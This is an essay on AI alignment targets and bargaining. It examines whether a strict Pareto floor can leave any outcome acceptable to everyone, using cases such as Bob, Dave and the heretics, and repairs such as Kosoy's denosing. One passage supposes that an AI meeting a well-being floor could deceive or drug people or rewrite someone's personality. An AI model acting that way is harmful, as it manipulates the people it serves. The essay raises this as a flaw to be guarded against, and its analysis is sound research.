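Making an AI more capable would not produce an outcome that suits everybody, because each additional outcome it could achieve is still either inside $P$ or outside it. An AI that could settle a million galaxies would have more ways to punish Dave and more ways to leave him alone, but it still could not do both. Cederborg concluded that a clever AI would only use its cleverness to confirm that the set of outcomes that suit everybody is empty.

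Doing nothing doesn't help either. By the time the AI chooses, somebody has already built it, so $X$ contains no world without AI. If the AI switches itself off, Bob can complain that it had the power to punish Dave and failed to use it. So if Bob uses his veto, Tomas dies and Bob is left with an idle AI, which he also ranks below the baseline.

Premise 3 fails if the punishment is mild enough. If Bob would settle for a small fine, Dave might pay it in return for what the AI could do for him. The proof works only if Bob insists on a punishment that Dave would refuse whatever the AI could do for him, such as eternal torture.

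In another version, Gregg and Jeff both want heretics to suffer but belong to different religions, and everyone is a heretic according to at least one of them. If the AI improves anybody's life, Gregg or Jeff thinks the world has become worse. Cederborg illustrated this with a deliberately terrible baseline, in which the AI makes everyone feel that they are on fire for as long as possible. Even then, Gregg or Jeff would object if the AI relieved one person's pain. People like them must be very rare, because both would have to care more about punishing heretics than about their own pain, but two such people are enough for the argument to work.

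Economists who look for Pareto improvements seldom face this difficulty. When an economist says that a tax reform would make everyone better off, they don't count people who want heretics to burn in hell and resent anything that makes heretics' lives more comfortable. That is a reasonable shortcut when such people have no power to stop the reform, but in a value bargain with a strict floor, any one of them could block the whole agreement.

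### A counterexample with twenty cakes

Martin Randall offered a counterexample in the online discussion of Cederborg's essay. Nine heretics and one fanatic have one cake each. One button can produce up to 20 more cakes, and another tortures heretics. A heretic's utility is the number of cakes they have minus the torture they suffer. The fanatic's utility is the number of cakes he has, plus the heretics' torture, minus the number of cakes the heretics receive. Randall proposed giving the fanatic 11 cakes and each heretic one, with no torture.

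The arithmetic is right. The proposal uses all 20 cakes, each heretic gains 1, and the fanatic gains 11 − 9 = 2. It is also the Nash solution if the starting position is the disagreement point. If the heretics share $h$ cakes equally and the fanatic gets the rest, his gain is $20 - 2h$, and Nash's rule maximizes

$$(20 - 2h)\left(\frac{h}{9}\right)^9$$

which is largest at $h = 9$. Randall admitted that this division isn't especially fair. If the fanatic had no feelings about the heretics, everyone would get two cakes, so his hostility earns him nine extra.

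The example shows that hostility alone does not empty the acceptable set. Suppose each cake for a heretic bothers the fanatic as much as losing $k$ cakes of his own. If cakes can be cut, the heretics can still have up to $20/(1+k)$ cakes, which is 10 when $k$ is 1 and about 1.8 when $k$ is 10. More cakes would help everybody. Randall argued more generally that Pareto improvements exist as long as the gains from an agreement outweigh people's wish to hurt each other. He thought they probably do in the real world, where fanatics and heretics already trade.

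However, the hostility in the example is one-sided. Suppose that Gregg and Jeff divide the cakes, and each minds the other's cake twice as much as he enjoys his own. Gregg then needs at least twice as many new cakes as Jeff, and Jeff needs at least twice as many as Gregg. They can agree only to make no cakes, whether the button works 20 times or 20 billion times.

Bob would not accept an unethical AI for any amount of cake, whereas the fanatic would accept an improvement in the heretics' lives if he got enough cake in return.

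### Whether Bob would change his mind

Randall doubted that anyone would still hold Bob's view after extrapolation. Heretics already go unpunished, and Bob tolerates ordinary trade that makes them better off. If there were no heretics, Bob would not mind an AI that punished nobody, so his objection to such an AI seems to serve some other goal. He would presumably also let an idle AI exist if enough heretics suffered in return, so he can't consider it infinitely bad. The idea of heresy might also make no sense to someone who knew how the universe works.

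Cederborg replied that Randall had misunderstood Bob's objection. Heretics go unpunished with or without the AI, but only one of these worlds has an unethical AI in charge. Who decides humanity's future matters to Bob for its own sake. In an earlier exchange on the same point, prompted by *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Cederborg argued that even erasing all heretics from the fanatics' memories would not satisfy them, because their objection is moral, not personal.

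Cederborg divided Bob's morality into common parts to show that Bob is less strange than he sounds. Many people think that a person's position can give them a strict duty, as a firefighter has at a burning house. Many would call Allan unethical if he saw a serious crime and could safely call the police but didn't. Many also believe that wrongdoers deserve punishment, and many care a great deal about who holds power. Bob combines these beliefs and applies them to an AI.

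Cederborg also explained why the AI's later good deeds might not change Bob's verdict. A murderer remains a murderer whatever he does afterward, just as an Olympic champion remains a champion. If "unethical" works the same way for Bob, he never weighs the AI's failure to punish Dave against the diseases it cures. Cederborg expected such a simple judgment to be more likely to survive reflection than a long chain of reasoning, in which Bob might find a mistake.

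Randall then put the chance that objections like Bob's leave no Pareto improvements at about 20 percent, and gave three reasons for thinking it unlikely:

- There was a 20 percent chance that such beliefs would not survive extrapolation, for example because there are objective moral truths.
- There was a 50 percent chance that some improvement would be compatible with them. The AI might create a successor that was unable to punish Dave and so had no duty to, or many human-level AIs that improved the world without deciding its fate.
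- There was an 80 percent chance that delegates who knew everything and could think forever would find an ingenious solution.

If the three escapes failed independently, the chance of all three failing would be 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 8 percent. Randall's overall figure is higher, which would make sense if the escapes tend to fail together. Randall also warned that the numbers were not stable or precise.

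Cederborg answered each point. Discovering an objective morality would not change Bob's mind unless he cared more about following it than about his own values. To Bob, creating a successor that can't punish Dave is just another way of leaving Dave unpunished, and releasing many human-level AIs is itself a decision about the fate of the world. The delegates' ingenuity would not help because the floor determines which outcomes they may discuss, so they would begin with an empty list. If they could negotiate around the floor, so could the fanatics' delegates, and heretics would lose their protection.

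Randall then noticed that Dalrymple's baseline contains no superintelligence. Against this baseline, creating the AI is enough to give Bob the future he dreads, even if the AI makes only one cake. "I think this is 100% correct," Randall wrote of this version of the argument. He suggested a no-action baseline instead, so that Bob could no longer object to the AI's existence. Cederborg answered with Bob2, who differs from Bob only in that he doesn't regard an AI that never acts as being in charge of anything. Bob2 would object as soon as the AI acted without punishing Dave. Randall found Bob2 less convincing than Bob, but agreed that people like Gregg and Jeff make it very likely that no Pareto improvements exist.

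The proof is valid, so the remaining question is whether even one Bob would in fact be left after extrapolation. A large population makes this more likely. If each of 8 billion people independently had a one-in-a-billion chance of sharing Bob's view, the chance that nobody did would be about 0.03 percent. That chance would reach 50 percent only if each person's chance of sharing the view were as low as about one in 11.5 billion.

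This calculation could mislead, because people's views may not be independent. If Bob gave up his view after learning some fact, the same fact might persuade everyone like him. But it would have to persuade all of them, including people whose religion or temperament the designer never imagined. The argument therefore seems stronger than Randall's 20 percent suggests.

### How many people wish others harm

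Randall supported the concession about Gregg and Jeff with two survey results. More than 16 percent of people would like to make some people suffer, even if it meant going to hell with them, and more than 20 percent would take a punch so that someone they disliked would get two. Both figures appeared in *What is malevolence?*, an online essay about cruel and callous personality traits. They come from a public dataset of over 37,000 people in more than 30 countries, which Morten Moshagen, Benjamin Hilbig and Ingo Zettler analyzed in a 2024 study of personality and political preferences.

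| Statement, in short | Strongly agree | Agree | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would go to hell to make some people suffer | 6.4% | 10.3% | 16.7% |
| Would take one punch so that a disliked person gets two | 7.7% | 13.4% | 21.1% |

The participants answered the D16, a questionnaire with 16 statements from Moshagen, Zettler and Hilbig's *Measuring the Dark Core of Personality*. Before the D16 existed, the psychologist David Marcus and colleagues had put the statement about punches to 1,200 people in a study of spite, according to GBH's *Why Are We Spiteful Even Though It Bites Us Back* (2014).

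The percentages are not adjusted to match each country's population. *What is malevolence?* says that perhaps 4 percent of participants were not sincere, but that more people probably hide such wishes than invent them. It adds that answers to one statement do not measure a personality trait.

Even taken at face value, these answers don't show that a sixth of humanity would veto every AI. By "some people", a respondent could mean only a violent former husband. Respondents also gave up nothing by agreeing with a statement about hell, whereas a person who rejects an AI could lose a cure they need. Most of those who agreed would probably accept an AI if it benefited them enough, like the fanatic who wanted cake and unlike Gregg.

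The survey also leaves out much of what matters about Bob, who wants the AI to punish heretics because he thinks it is right. He could believe that without enjoying anyone's pain. A question about revenge is a little closer to his case. In a long-running German household survey, about 12 percent of participants in 2021 agreed that they take revenge when they are seriously wronged. But Bob hasn't been wronged, and someone who wants revenge on one person might be happy with an AI that cured everybody else.

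The survey makes it implausible that such wishes are too rare to matter. The world has about 6 billion adults, and 16.7 percent of them would be about a billion people. If only one in a million of that billion would turn down every benefit rather than let an enemy prosper, that would still be about a thousand people.

### Vetoes without hostility

People can also veto each other's outcomes without wishing anyone harm. Cederborg imagined Intef and Ahmose, who follow different versions of the ancient Egyptian religion. Builders once took the stones of an old temple to make a newer one, which was later destroyed too. Intef thinks anyone who can must use the stones to restore the older temple, and Ahmose thinks the same about the newer one. Most people would happily let either man have his way. But the stones can go into only one temple at a time, so if each man would rather have no AI than one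 that restores the wrong temple or neither, the acceptable set is empty.

A milder Intef might accept a perfect copy of his temple and a long, healthy life. In general, an AI can win an objector's consent only if some benefit would bring the objector back up to their baseline and the AI can provide it without pushing anyone else below theirs.

#### Losing rank or power

Some people care about how much they have compared with others. Marcus's survey included several statements about this. Washington State University's *Spite raised to a new scale* quotes one in which a student would rather nobody got extra credit than see others get more. The Columbian's *In spite of it all* lists another from the researchers' collection, about preferring that nobody get a raise if co-workers would get larger ones. Such people would see it as a loss if an AI made everyone richer but helped the poor most.

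The terms they would accept depend on how they weigh their own gains against their position. Without AI, Victoria would have 300 units of resources and Samuel would have 10, so her lead, the ratio of her resources to his, would be 30. The table shows the most that an AI could give Samuel without Victoria vetoing the outcome. In the second row, doubling her resources matters as much to her as doubling her lead.

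| What Victoria cares about | Samuel's limit if they share 1,000 units | Samuel's limit if they share 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Her own resources | 700 | 999,700 |
| Her own resources and her lead | 92 | about 909,500 |
| Her lead only | 32 | about 32,300 |
| Keeping Samuel poor | 10 | 10 |

In the second row, greater wealth almost removes the problem. Samuel's possible share rises from 9 percent to 91 percent because Victoria becomes rich enough not to mind that he has overtaken her. In the third row, he can never have more than about 3 percent, however productive the AI is, and in the last row he gets nothing beyond his baseline.

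Still, the acceptable set isn't empty for any of these versions of Victoria. The baseline describes a single world with one ranking from rich to poor, so an AI could keep everyone's relative position by multiplying everyone's resources by the same number. But the vetoes would prevent anyone from overtaking a person who minded being overtaken.

The same is true of power. The dictator who would have ruled Mina without AI might give up his position for a palace and another two centuries of life. But if he wants only to go on ruling real people who cannot leave, no offer will persuade him to free her. The AI could then satisfy his floor by leaving her under his rule, and this would satisfy her floor too, because he would have ruled her without AI anyway.

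But an AI also affects rank by being more capable than any person. A president who had the final say on every question would no longer be the most powerful decision-maker in the country. Most people could probably get used to this. Computers have been able to beat the best human chess players since the late 1990s, but people still compete to be world champion. But someone who could not bear having a superior would veto every outcome, because even an idle superintelligence could overrule them if it chose to act.

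#### Accepting only a chance at dominance

Roland, a hypothetical general, has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ruling his country if nobody builds advanced AI. If ruling is worth 1 to him and an ordinary life is worth 0, his baseline is 0.001. The AI could offer him a long and comfortable life, but he cares so little for comfort that this is worth only 0.0001 to him, so he refuses.

Roland would accept a lottery with about a 0.09 percent chance of ruling and the comfortable life otherwise. His fellow citizens might accept it too if the floor covered only expected utility, since they would have faced a slightly greater chance of his rule without AI. But a floor that applied to every possible result would forbid the lottery, because the citizens would fall below their baselines if Roland won and he would fall below his if he lost. Under that floor he would accept only a guarantee of ruling, which the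 citizens would veto. So the strict floor that stopped the fanatic from gambling with hell would also let Roland veto everything his fellow citizens could accept.

Few people are in Roland's position. A clerk may want power just as much, but a clerk has almost no chance of getting it without AI, so their baseline is close to 0 and they would do better with the comfortable life. Only people who already have armies, governments or fortunes can use this veto. They could obstruct the project, so their objections would matter politically even if the rule ignored them.

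#### Wanting a future made by people

Hanna has no enemies and no ambition to rule. She wants humanity to make its own history. She values a cure more if researchers find it after decades of work than if a machine finds it. She would rather live in a poorer world where people still decide what happens.

Suppose first that she would accept an AI that prevented disasters and otherwise stayed out of science, art and politics. Her veto would then rule out a great deal, including an AI that cured Tomas. He could not use his own veto to insist on a cure, because he would have died without AI. People can veto only outcomes that are worse for them than the baseline, so those with low baselines have little to bargain with.

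A stricter Hanna would also object to the limited AI. If a superintelligence steps back and lets people run their own affairs, they do so because it allows them to, and she would find that unacceptable. Since she would accept no outcome, her veto alone leaves the acceptable set empty. Bob would accept some outcomes, so his veto empties the set only when combined with Dave's.

She is also hard to compensate. Any extra money, health or time would come from the AI, and she objects to depending on it. The AI could make people forget that it existed, but she would still prefer a world where it had never existed.

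### Objections to danger and objections to existence

Surveys show that many people don't want anyone to build superintelligence. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published a survey of 2,000 US adults. In it, 64 percent thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever do so. Only 5 percent supported fast, unregulated development. In January 2025, the polling company YouGov surveyed 2,344 British adults for the campaign group Control AI. Sixty percent would outlaw AI smarter than humans, and 87 percent wanted a law requiring developers to prove that their systems are safe before releasing them.

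These figures don't show how many people would veto a safe AI. Let $g$ be the utility of life with an AI that works well, $c$ the utility of a catastrophe and $q$ the chance of one. A person is willing to go ahead if

$$(1-q)\,g + q\,c \geq b$$

Suppose that life without AI is worth 40 to both Elena and Hanna, and that a catastrophe is worth −1,000. A safe AI would be worth 80 to Elena and 30 to Hanna. Elena would accept any risk of catastrophe below 40/1,080, or about 3.7 percent, while Hanna would refuse even if there were no risk. If both believe that the risk is 10 percent, both will tell a pollster that nobody should build superintelligence, but only Elena would change her mind if the AI were made safe.

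The US survey's figure of 64 percent combines people who want proof of safety with people who never want superhuman AI. Even people who answer "never" could do so because they doubt that anyone could prove such a system safe. To separate objections about safety from objections to the AI itself, a poll would have to ask whether people would still rather nobody had built it if it were certain to be safe.

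A proposed law raises the same difficulty. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, according to *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, published in the magazine Reason that November. Elena and Hanna could both support the bill, and we still wouldn't know which of them would change her mind about a safe system.

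There is some evidence that people object to AI for reasons other than danger. In a survey of about 5,000 US adults in June 2025, the Pew Research Center found that 73 percent thought AI should play no role in advising people about their faith in God, and about two thirds thought the same about judging whether two people could fall in love. Some respondents may have doubted that AI would give good advice. Others probably thought that these matters belong to people, as Hanna thinks history does. But an AI can stay out of religion and romance, so most of these objections would limit what it did rather than rule it out.

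An objection to danger can also amount to a veto in practice, because the AI would have to be safe enough for the most cautious person in the bargain. Someone who valued a catastrophe at −1,000,000 instead of −1,000 would accept a risk of only about 0.004 percent. But that person should also worry about nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which lower their baseline. If the AI reduced the total risk, they would have more reason than anyone to want it.

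Other people object that nobody asked for their consent. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, an open letter from October 2025, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was both broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and controllable and "strong public buy-in". A safe AI would meet the first condition but not necessarily the second. If a company built it without public support, nothing the AI did could change that, so someone who cared enough about consent might reject every outcome.

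A vote before anyone built the AI could satisfy most people who care about consent, but it would not meet a strict floor. If 99.9 percent of the world's people welcomed a safe AI, about 8 million would not, and the floor would let any one of them who still preferred no AI block it for everyone else.

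## Changing the rule to reduce vetoes

Bob can block Tomas's cure because the floor compares every outcome with a world that has no AI and counts anything Bob dislikes about the difference. A designer could choose a different world for the comparison, ignore some of Bob's preferences, or stop requiring that an outcome satisfy everyone. But a change that removes Bob's veto may also remove one that someone else needs.

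### Comparing outcomes with an idle AI

Randall's repair uses the no-action baseline. Let $b_i^0$ be the utility that person $i$ would have if somebody built the AI and it then did nothing. The acceptable set becomes

$$A^0 = \{x \in X : u_i(x) \geq b_i^0 \text{ for every person } i\}$$

Randall reasoned that if building the AI was wrong, nothing the AI does afterward can undo that, so people should judge its options by their effect on the future. There is also always at least one option that leaves no one below the baseline, because doing nothing leaves everyone exactly at it.

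Suppose a world without AI is worth 40 to Bob and a future under an unethical AI is worth about −50. He thinks an idle AI that leaves Dave unpunished is already unethical, so his baseline falls from 40 to −50. If the AI then cures diseases and still leaves Dave alone, Bob's better health brings him up to −45. He can no longer veto this outcome, so Tomas gets his cure.

Cederborg's Bob2 keeps his veto under this rule. He doesn't think an idle AI is in charge of anything, so a future with one is still worth 40 to him, while a future in which the AI acts without punishing Dave is worth −45. Dave vetoes the punishment, so the AI can only do nothing. Cederborg considers both views of an idle AI reasonable and expects that, among billions of people, many would share Bob2's. Learning more would not change Bob2's mind, because he and Bob disagree about values rather than facts.

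This change weakens protection for people who would be harmed by the AI's mere existence or by what happens while it is idle, as Elena would be when competitors took her clients. Randall also pointed out that the builders of an idle AI would probably try something else, or another group would. If the next AI killed everyone, the floor would guarantee people little more than a few extra years of life.

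### Kosoy's two-stage bargain

Another approach keeps the AI from counting nosy preferences. Kosoy developed a procedure for this, which she called "denosing", in response to a commenter's question. The commenter asked why a bargain would forbid a large group from simulating a person they hated in order to punish that person, if only the victim and a few others objected.

Let $x_i$ be everything that person $i$ ever experiences, $x_{-i}$ everything that the other participants experience, and $y$ anything else that people care about, such as the state of a temple that nobody visits. Person $i$'s denosed utility is

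$$(D_i u_i)(x_i, x_{-i}, y) = \max_{x'} \; u_i(x_i, x', y)$$

where $x'$ ranges over all the experiences that the other participants could have. The AI keeps person $i$'s own experiences and $y$ as they are, and imagines that everyone else's experiences are exactly what person $i$ would like them to be. The bargain then has four steps:

1. Replace everyone's utility with its denosed version.
2. Find a bargaining solution for these utilities, with everyone's death as the disagreement point. Call this provisional agreement $\mu_0$.
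3. Calculate what $\mu_0$ is worth to each person by their original utility, $d_i^1 = E_{\mu_0}[u_i]$.
4. Bargain again with the original utilities, using $d^1$ as the disagreement point, and carry out the result.

The procedure protects Viktor, whom a million people hate. His happiness $v$ lowered each of the others' utility from 1 to $1 - 0.1v$, so Nash's rule left him barely better off than dead. After denosing, each of the others has a utility of 1 whatever happens to Viktor, because the AI imagines him as miserable as they would like. The product of the utilities is now largest at $v = 1$, so the provisional agreement gives Viktor 1 and everyone else 0.9 by their original utilities. The second bargain cannot make him worse off than that, so he keeps his good life.

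Now suppose Bob would rather see everyone die than let an AI leave Dave unpunished. For the first bargain, the AI imagines that Dave is suffering as Bob demands, so Bob's remaining wishes are ordinary ones such as health and comfort. The resulting provisional agreement gives both men good lives. Bob cannot reject this agreement, only changes to it that he likes less.

The second bargain lets people's concern for one another count again when everyone gains from it. Suppose Ana and Ben each have something in their private world that they hardly value but the other hates. They can agree to remove both.

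Bob loses protection, because the final outcome can be one he ranks below death. A loving parent also loses some protection. In the first bargain, the AI treats a mother as if her daughter's life were going perfectly, so the daughter's share depends on the daughter's own preferences. If that leaves the daughter with a poor life, her mother cannot veto it. Animals and people not yet born are not participants, so their lives belong to $y$, and both concern for them and a wish to hurt them still count.

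Intef and Ahmose's temple stones belong to $y$ as well, so denosing doesn't resolve their conflict. For outliers, Kosoy suggested "amplified denosing", in which the AI also imagines that $y$ is whatever the person would like. The AI cannot do this for everyone, because then nobody's preferences would determine $y$. A commenter worried that the method might be applied to altruists who would accept extinction to prevent suffering. Kosoy said she was comfortable applying it to those who would truly stick to that view, though she doubted there were many.

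#### Copies inside someone else's experience

The commenter also found a way for nosy preferences to affect the provisional agreement. Suppose Gregg wants to experience Dave's suffering in every detail, through an exact simulation of Dave's mind. Gregg's own experiences would then include those of a copy of Dave. If the AI lets Gregg decide what the copy feels, the provisional agreement can include the copy's suffering. The second bargain starts from that agreement, so Gregg can refuse to change it even if Dave is horrified.

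The AI could instead treat the copy as Dave. Gregg's denosed utility would then be calculated as if the copy suffered, even though the copy felt whatever Dave wanted. The commenter imagined somebody who wishes to experience Hitler's suffering and gets Hitler's wildest fantasies. A ban on copies might not be enough, because a person's mind may already consist of parts that have their own experiences. Today's people could also become parts of larger minds in the distant future.

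Kosoy replied that only people alive at the AI's launch are participants, so the parts of a mind have no separate claim. To handle copies, she hoped to define denosing within infra-Bayesian physicalism, a mathematical theory of agents as part of the physical world. The first bargain would then ignore whether anything was running another participant's mind. Almost anything Gregg saw would satisfy his wish to watch Dave suffer, because it could be interpreted as a simulation of Dave. Kosoy was cautiously optimistic but admitted that the theory had a bigger unsolved problem.

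The commenter then asked whether Gregg could describe his victim indirectly, for example by asking to see someone suffer in circumstances that gave strong evidence the person was Dave. Blocking such descriptions could also prevent people from specifying things they wanted to do together, although the second bargain could restore many of these activities. Denosing therefore works well in simple cases like Viktor's, but nobody has shown that it works for minds that an AI can copy.

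### Older arguments for ignoring nosy preferences

Philosophers and economists had defended such filters long before anyone applied them to AI. Harsanyi did so in an essay in Sen and Williams's collection *Utilitarianism and beyond*. He based utilitarian morality on goodwill toward other people, and argued that goodwill toward a sadist cannot require anyone to help the sadist hurt somebody. He would therefore ignore preferences that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice, while still counting the people who hold them as members of the moral community.

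The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), wanted to exclude kind preferences about other people as well as hostile ones. Suppose a town must choose between a swimming pool and a theater, and many people who never swim vote for the pool because they admire swimmers. Dworkin objected that these votes count the swimmers' interests twice, once through their own preferences and again through their admirers'. Counting preferences based on contempt makes the despised person's interests count for less than other people's.

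Bob's wish for Dave to be punished might pass Harsanyi's test for malice, because Bob thinks the punishment is right. Dworkin would ignore that wish whatever Bob's motive, but he would also ignore a mother's wish for her daughter to be happy. Ignoring wishes about other people is a reasonable way to stop popular people from getting more than their share, but it is dangerous for those who depend on others to speak for them, such as animals and people with severe dementia.

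A filter also needs a way to tell different kinds of preferences apart. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) distinguishes self-regarding preferences from all-things-considered preferences, which include a person's social and moral views. Alignment methods often collect preferences without specifying which kind they are. If somebody tells an AI that they would choose the pool, the answer alone doesn't show whether they like to swim.

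#### Sen's conflict between liberty and unanimity

A filter can make an AI reject something that everyone wants. Sen's *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970) illustrates the problem using a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes. At most one of two people, Prude and Lewd, can read it.

| | Prude's ranking | Lewd's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it |
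| Middle | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Worst | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

*A Model for the Capability Approach* (2025) retells the story with a planner who decides that each person should choose whether to read the book. Lewd would rather read it than have nobody read it, so the planner ranks "Lewd reads it" above "nobody reads it". Prude would rather nobody read it than read it himself, so the planner ranks "nobody reads it" above "Prude reads it". These rankings make "Lewd reads it" the best outcome, but both men would rather Prude read it than Lewd. If the planner also follows that shared preference, the ranking becomes circular, with every outcome ranked below another.

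Sen proved that no rule can avoid circles for every possible set of preferences if it always follows unanimous preferences and gives at least two people the final say over some choice of their own. Later work has not found an easy way to avoid this problem. Mapping Ignorance, a science website, describes a proof by the philosopher Hun Chung that the conflict can persist even when people understand and describe the same events differently.

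A filter that ignored nosy preferences completely would give the book to Lewd, although both would rather Prude read it. Kosoy's procedure starts with Lewd reading it and then lets the two agree to give it to Prude. This seems better, because each person keeps their liberty until they choose to trade it. A critic could reply that Prude agrees to read something he dislikes only to keep it from Lewd, and that a liberal society shouldn't encourage such trades.

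*When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) uses a weaker form of liberty, which gives a person the final say between two options only when everyone else's utility is the same under both. That would not help Dave, because Bob's utility depends on whether Dave suffers, and it would not protect anyone else from a nosy neighbor either.

### Equanimous volition

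Randall wanted a narrower filter, aimed at people he called "utility inverters", who want others to be worse off. It would let people prefer that Dave stop cracking his knuckles but not that he suffer. Randall suggested two places to apply it:

- In the bargain itself, the AI would remove the wish for others to suffer from everyone's extrapolated preferences. Randall called this "Coherent Extrapolation of Equanimous Volition".
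- In the test for acceptable outcomes, nobody could reject an outcome because it made Dave happier, but they could still reject one because his knuckle cracking annoyed them.

Randall expected the objection that Gregg might simply enjoy the sight of burning heretics. In that case, the AI could show him convincing images of them without hurting anybody.

Cederborg replied that neither version removes Bob's objection, because Bob objects to an unethical AI and not to Dave's happiness as such. Images of a burning Dave would not satisfy Bob either, because he cares about what the AI really does. The filter would take protection away from Gregg, who objects to heretics being happy, but Bob would keep his veto.

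Removing the wish for suffering from people's preferences would not make the bargain safe for heretics. Cederborg imagined George, who thinks it would be "sort of nice" if heretics received a certain treatment. George could ask that heretics be put in whatever situation he himself would most regret being in, without mentioning their feelings. If the disagreement point were an unrestricted random-dictator lottery, the chance of George winning would still force heretics to offer him concessions.

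Cederborg described AI47 to show how far the problem extends. AI47 ignores every preference that refers to AI47 or to any human, as well as preferences that are dangerous, hateful or hard to satisfy. If it does nothing, somebody eventually launches an unaligned AI that kills everyone and destroys the temple stones. Intef and Ahmose regard this as an accident, like an earthquake. Intef prefers it to a capable AI that leaves the older temple in ruins, and so rejects every action that doesn't restore that temple. Ahmose rejects every action that doesn't restore the newer one, for the same reason.

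This example shows that harmless preferences can conflict, but the filter is part of the cause. AI47 ignores preferences about humans, so Intef's wish to save his family doesn't count and he can bargain only over the stones. If all his preferences counted, he might accept the wrong temple to keep everyone alive.

### A say over preferences about oneself

Cederborg prefers to give people control over the preferences that concern them. *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* states a rule from Steve's point of view. The AI may take a preference about Steve into account only if at least one of two conditions holds:

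1. The preference counts as concern for Steve's well-being.
2. Steve would approve of the AI taking it into account.

Everyone in the bargain has the same protection. The AI ignores Bob's wish to have Dave punished because it is about Dave, it isn't concern for Dave's well-being, and Dave would not approve of it. The fanatics who wanted to hurt heretics lose their bargaining power for the same reason. A mother's wish for her daughter to be happy still counts, which is an advantage over Dworkin's filter.

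The rule produces a different kind of AI from one that simply does what a group wants. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* imagines that everyone except Dave wants him to stop being the kind of person who likes to crack his knuckles. They agree about everything else, feel equally strongly about this issue, and have no objection to changing his personality. An AI that follows the group changes Dave, while one that gives him a say leaves him alone. Cederborg concludes that no AI can both follow the group and give individuals this say, and that an AI must give it to them to be safe for them. In a comment on *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Cederborg called such influence necessary "but far from sufficient".

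Cederborg also considers this safer than designing the extrapolation to make Bob harmless. A method that turned Bob into someone who no longer wanted Dave punished would apply to everyone else too, and nobody could foresee what it would do to them. It would be better to extrapolate Bob honestly and then give Dave a say over what Bob wants for him.

It is hard to decide which preferences are about Steve. Cederborg admits that some cases are unclear, and one of them is central to the problem. Bob's wish to have Dave punished is about Dave, but his wish not to live under an unethical AI seems to be about the AI, or about Bob's own life. If the second wish counts, Bob keeps his veto. If the AI ignores it because it depends on how Dave is treated, the AI may also have to ignore many innocent wishes, such as Hanna's wish for people to make their own discoveries, which depends on what other people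 do.

A broad definition can also protect the wrong person. Mina wants to remove the dictator who rules her country. Because this preference is about the dictator and he would not approve, the AI might have to ignore it. Mina could restate it as a wish to live in a free country, but Bob could also restate his preference as a wish to live in a world without unpunished heretics. To separate these cases, the designer needs a theory of which parts of life belong to whom. The designer also needs such a theory to handle preferences about two people, such as Ana's wish to marry Ben.

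The exception for concern also has a gap, because Bob might sincerely believe that punishment would save Dave's soul and so want it for Dave's own good. An AI could reject Bob's view of well-being, but its designer would then have chosen between rival accounts of what is good for Dave. A safer version would drop the first condition and require Dave's consent even to kindness, but it would give less protection to babies and others who cannot form a view about what people want for them.

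### Loosening the requirement of unanimity

The remaining repairs keep the no-AI baseline but no longer let every participant reject an outcome by their own ranking.

One change is to measure only well-being and use each person's baseline level as a floor, so that an outcome $x$ is acceptable if $w_i(x) \geq w_i^0$ for every person $i$. Bob can be healthier and live longer while Dave goes unpunished, so the outcome can meet both men's floors. Even if Dave's freedom upsets Bob, the AI can compensate Bob with other benefits. Hanna can't veto an AI that makes her comfortable, but if well-being means feeling happy, the AI could meet her floor by deceiving or drugging her. It could also rewrite Dave's personality, as long as he was just as happy afterward. A well-being floor therefore needs a separate rule against such interference.

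Allowing small losses would reduce vetoes over mild objections. The rule would need a separate unit for each person's losses, because utilities have no common scale. Suppose it permits a loss of up to 5 percent of the distance between a person's worst and best outcomes. In Yudkowsky's example, heaven was worth 1, nothing 0 and hell −100, so the rule would permit a loss of about 5, five times the difference between heaven and nothing. Using 5 percent of the distance from the baseline to the best outcome would permit a loss of only 0.05. Someone who slightly resented a neighbor's wealth would then lose their veto, but Bob would keep his, because his loss would be much larger. However, the AI could impose a minor punishment on Dave without his consent.

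A designer might instead drop the most extreme participants until some outcome is acceptable to the rest. Removing either Bob or Dave would solve the problem, though the usual assumption is that Bob would have to go. If Dave were removed, the AI could punish him and satisfy Bob. A rule that drops as few people as possible would remove whichever side has fewer people, so it would remove Dave if he were the only heretic among a million people like Bob. Reflection might not make extreme views rarer. In the discussion of Kosoy's proposal, a commenter expected intelligent and creative people to hold a wider variety of moral views, because they can reason their way to positions that others would never consider. Excluding people with unusual views could therefore remove some of the most thoughtful participants.

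The last option is the compensation test, which the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939. A change passes if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, even if they never do. Farid could gain enough from AI to make up for Elena's lost clients, so the test would permit an outcome in which he keeps all his gains and she is ruined. The test doesn't remove Bob's veto, because no payment would make him accept an unethical AI. Economists sometimes avoid this problem by asking how much the losers would pay to prevent a change, which limits the weight of Bob's objection to what he can afford. Dave's objection is limited in the same way, so if Bob were rich and Dave poor, Bob could offer more for the punishment than Dave could offer to avoid it.

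#### The people who can just barely be bought off

Cederborg warned that even if a smaller group made agreement possible, the result could be terrible, because people like Bob who can barely be bribed would dominate it. They would mainly ask for control over the conditions in which other people live, rather than for money. Cederborg thinks the outcome could be worse than extinction for many people outside the group and barely better than extinction for many inside it. Loosening the rules for the whole population would have a similar effect.

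A simplified example shows why. Suppose the AI can give everyone else benefits worth 100 points in total, and several objectors demand restrictions on other people's lives. Meeting the strictest demand also meets the milder ones. The designer drops every objector whose demand would cost 100 points or more and satisfies the rest. If the remaining demands would cost 10, 40 and 95 points, everyone else gets 5. With $m$ objectors whose demands are spread randomly and evenly between 0 and 100, the expected amount left over is

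$$\frac{100}{m+1}$$

This is 10 points with 9 objectors and a tenth of a point with 999. A larger population is more likely to include somebody whose demand falls just below the limit.

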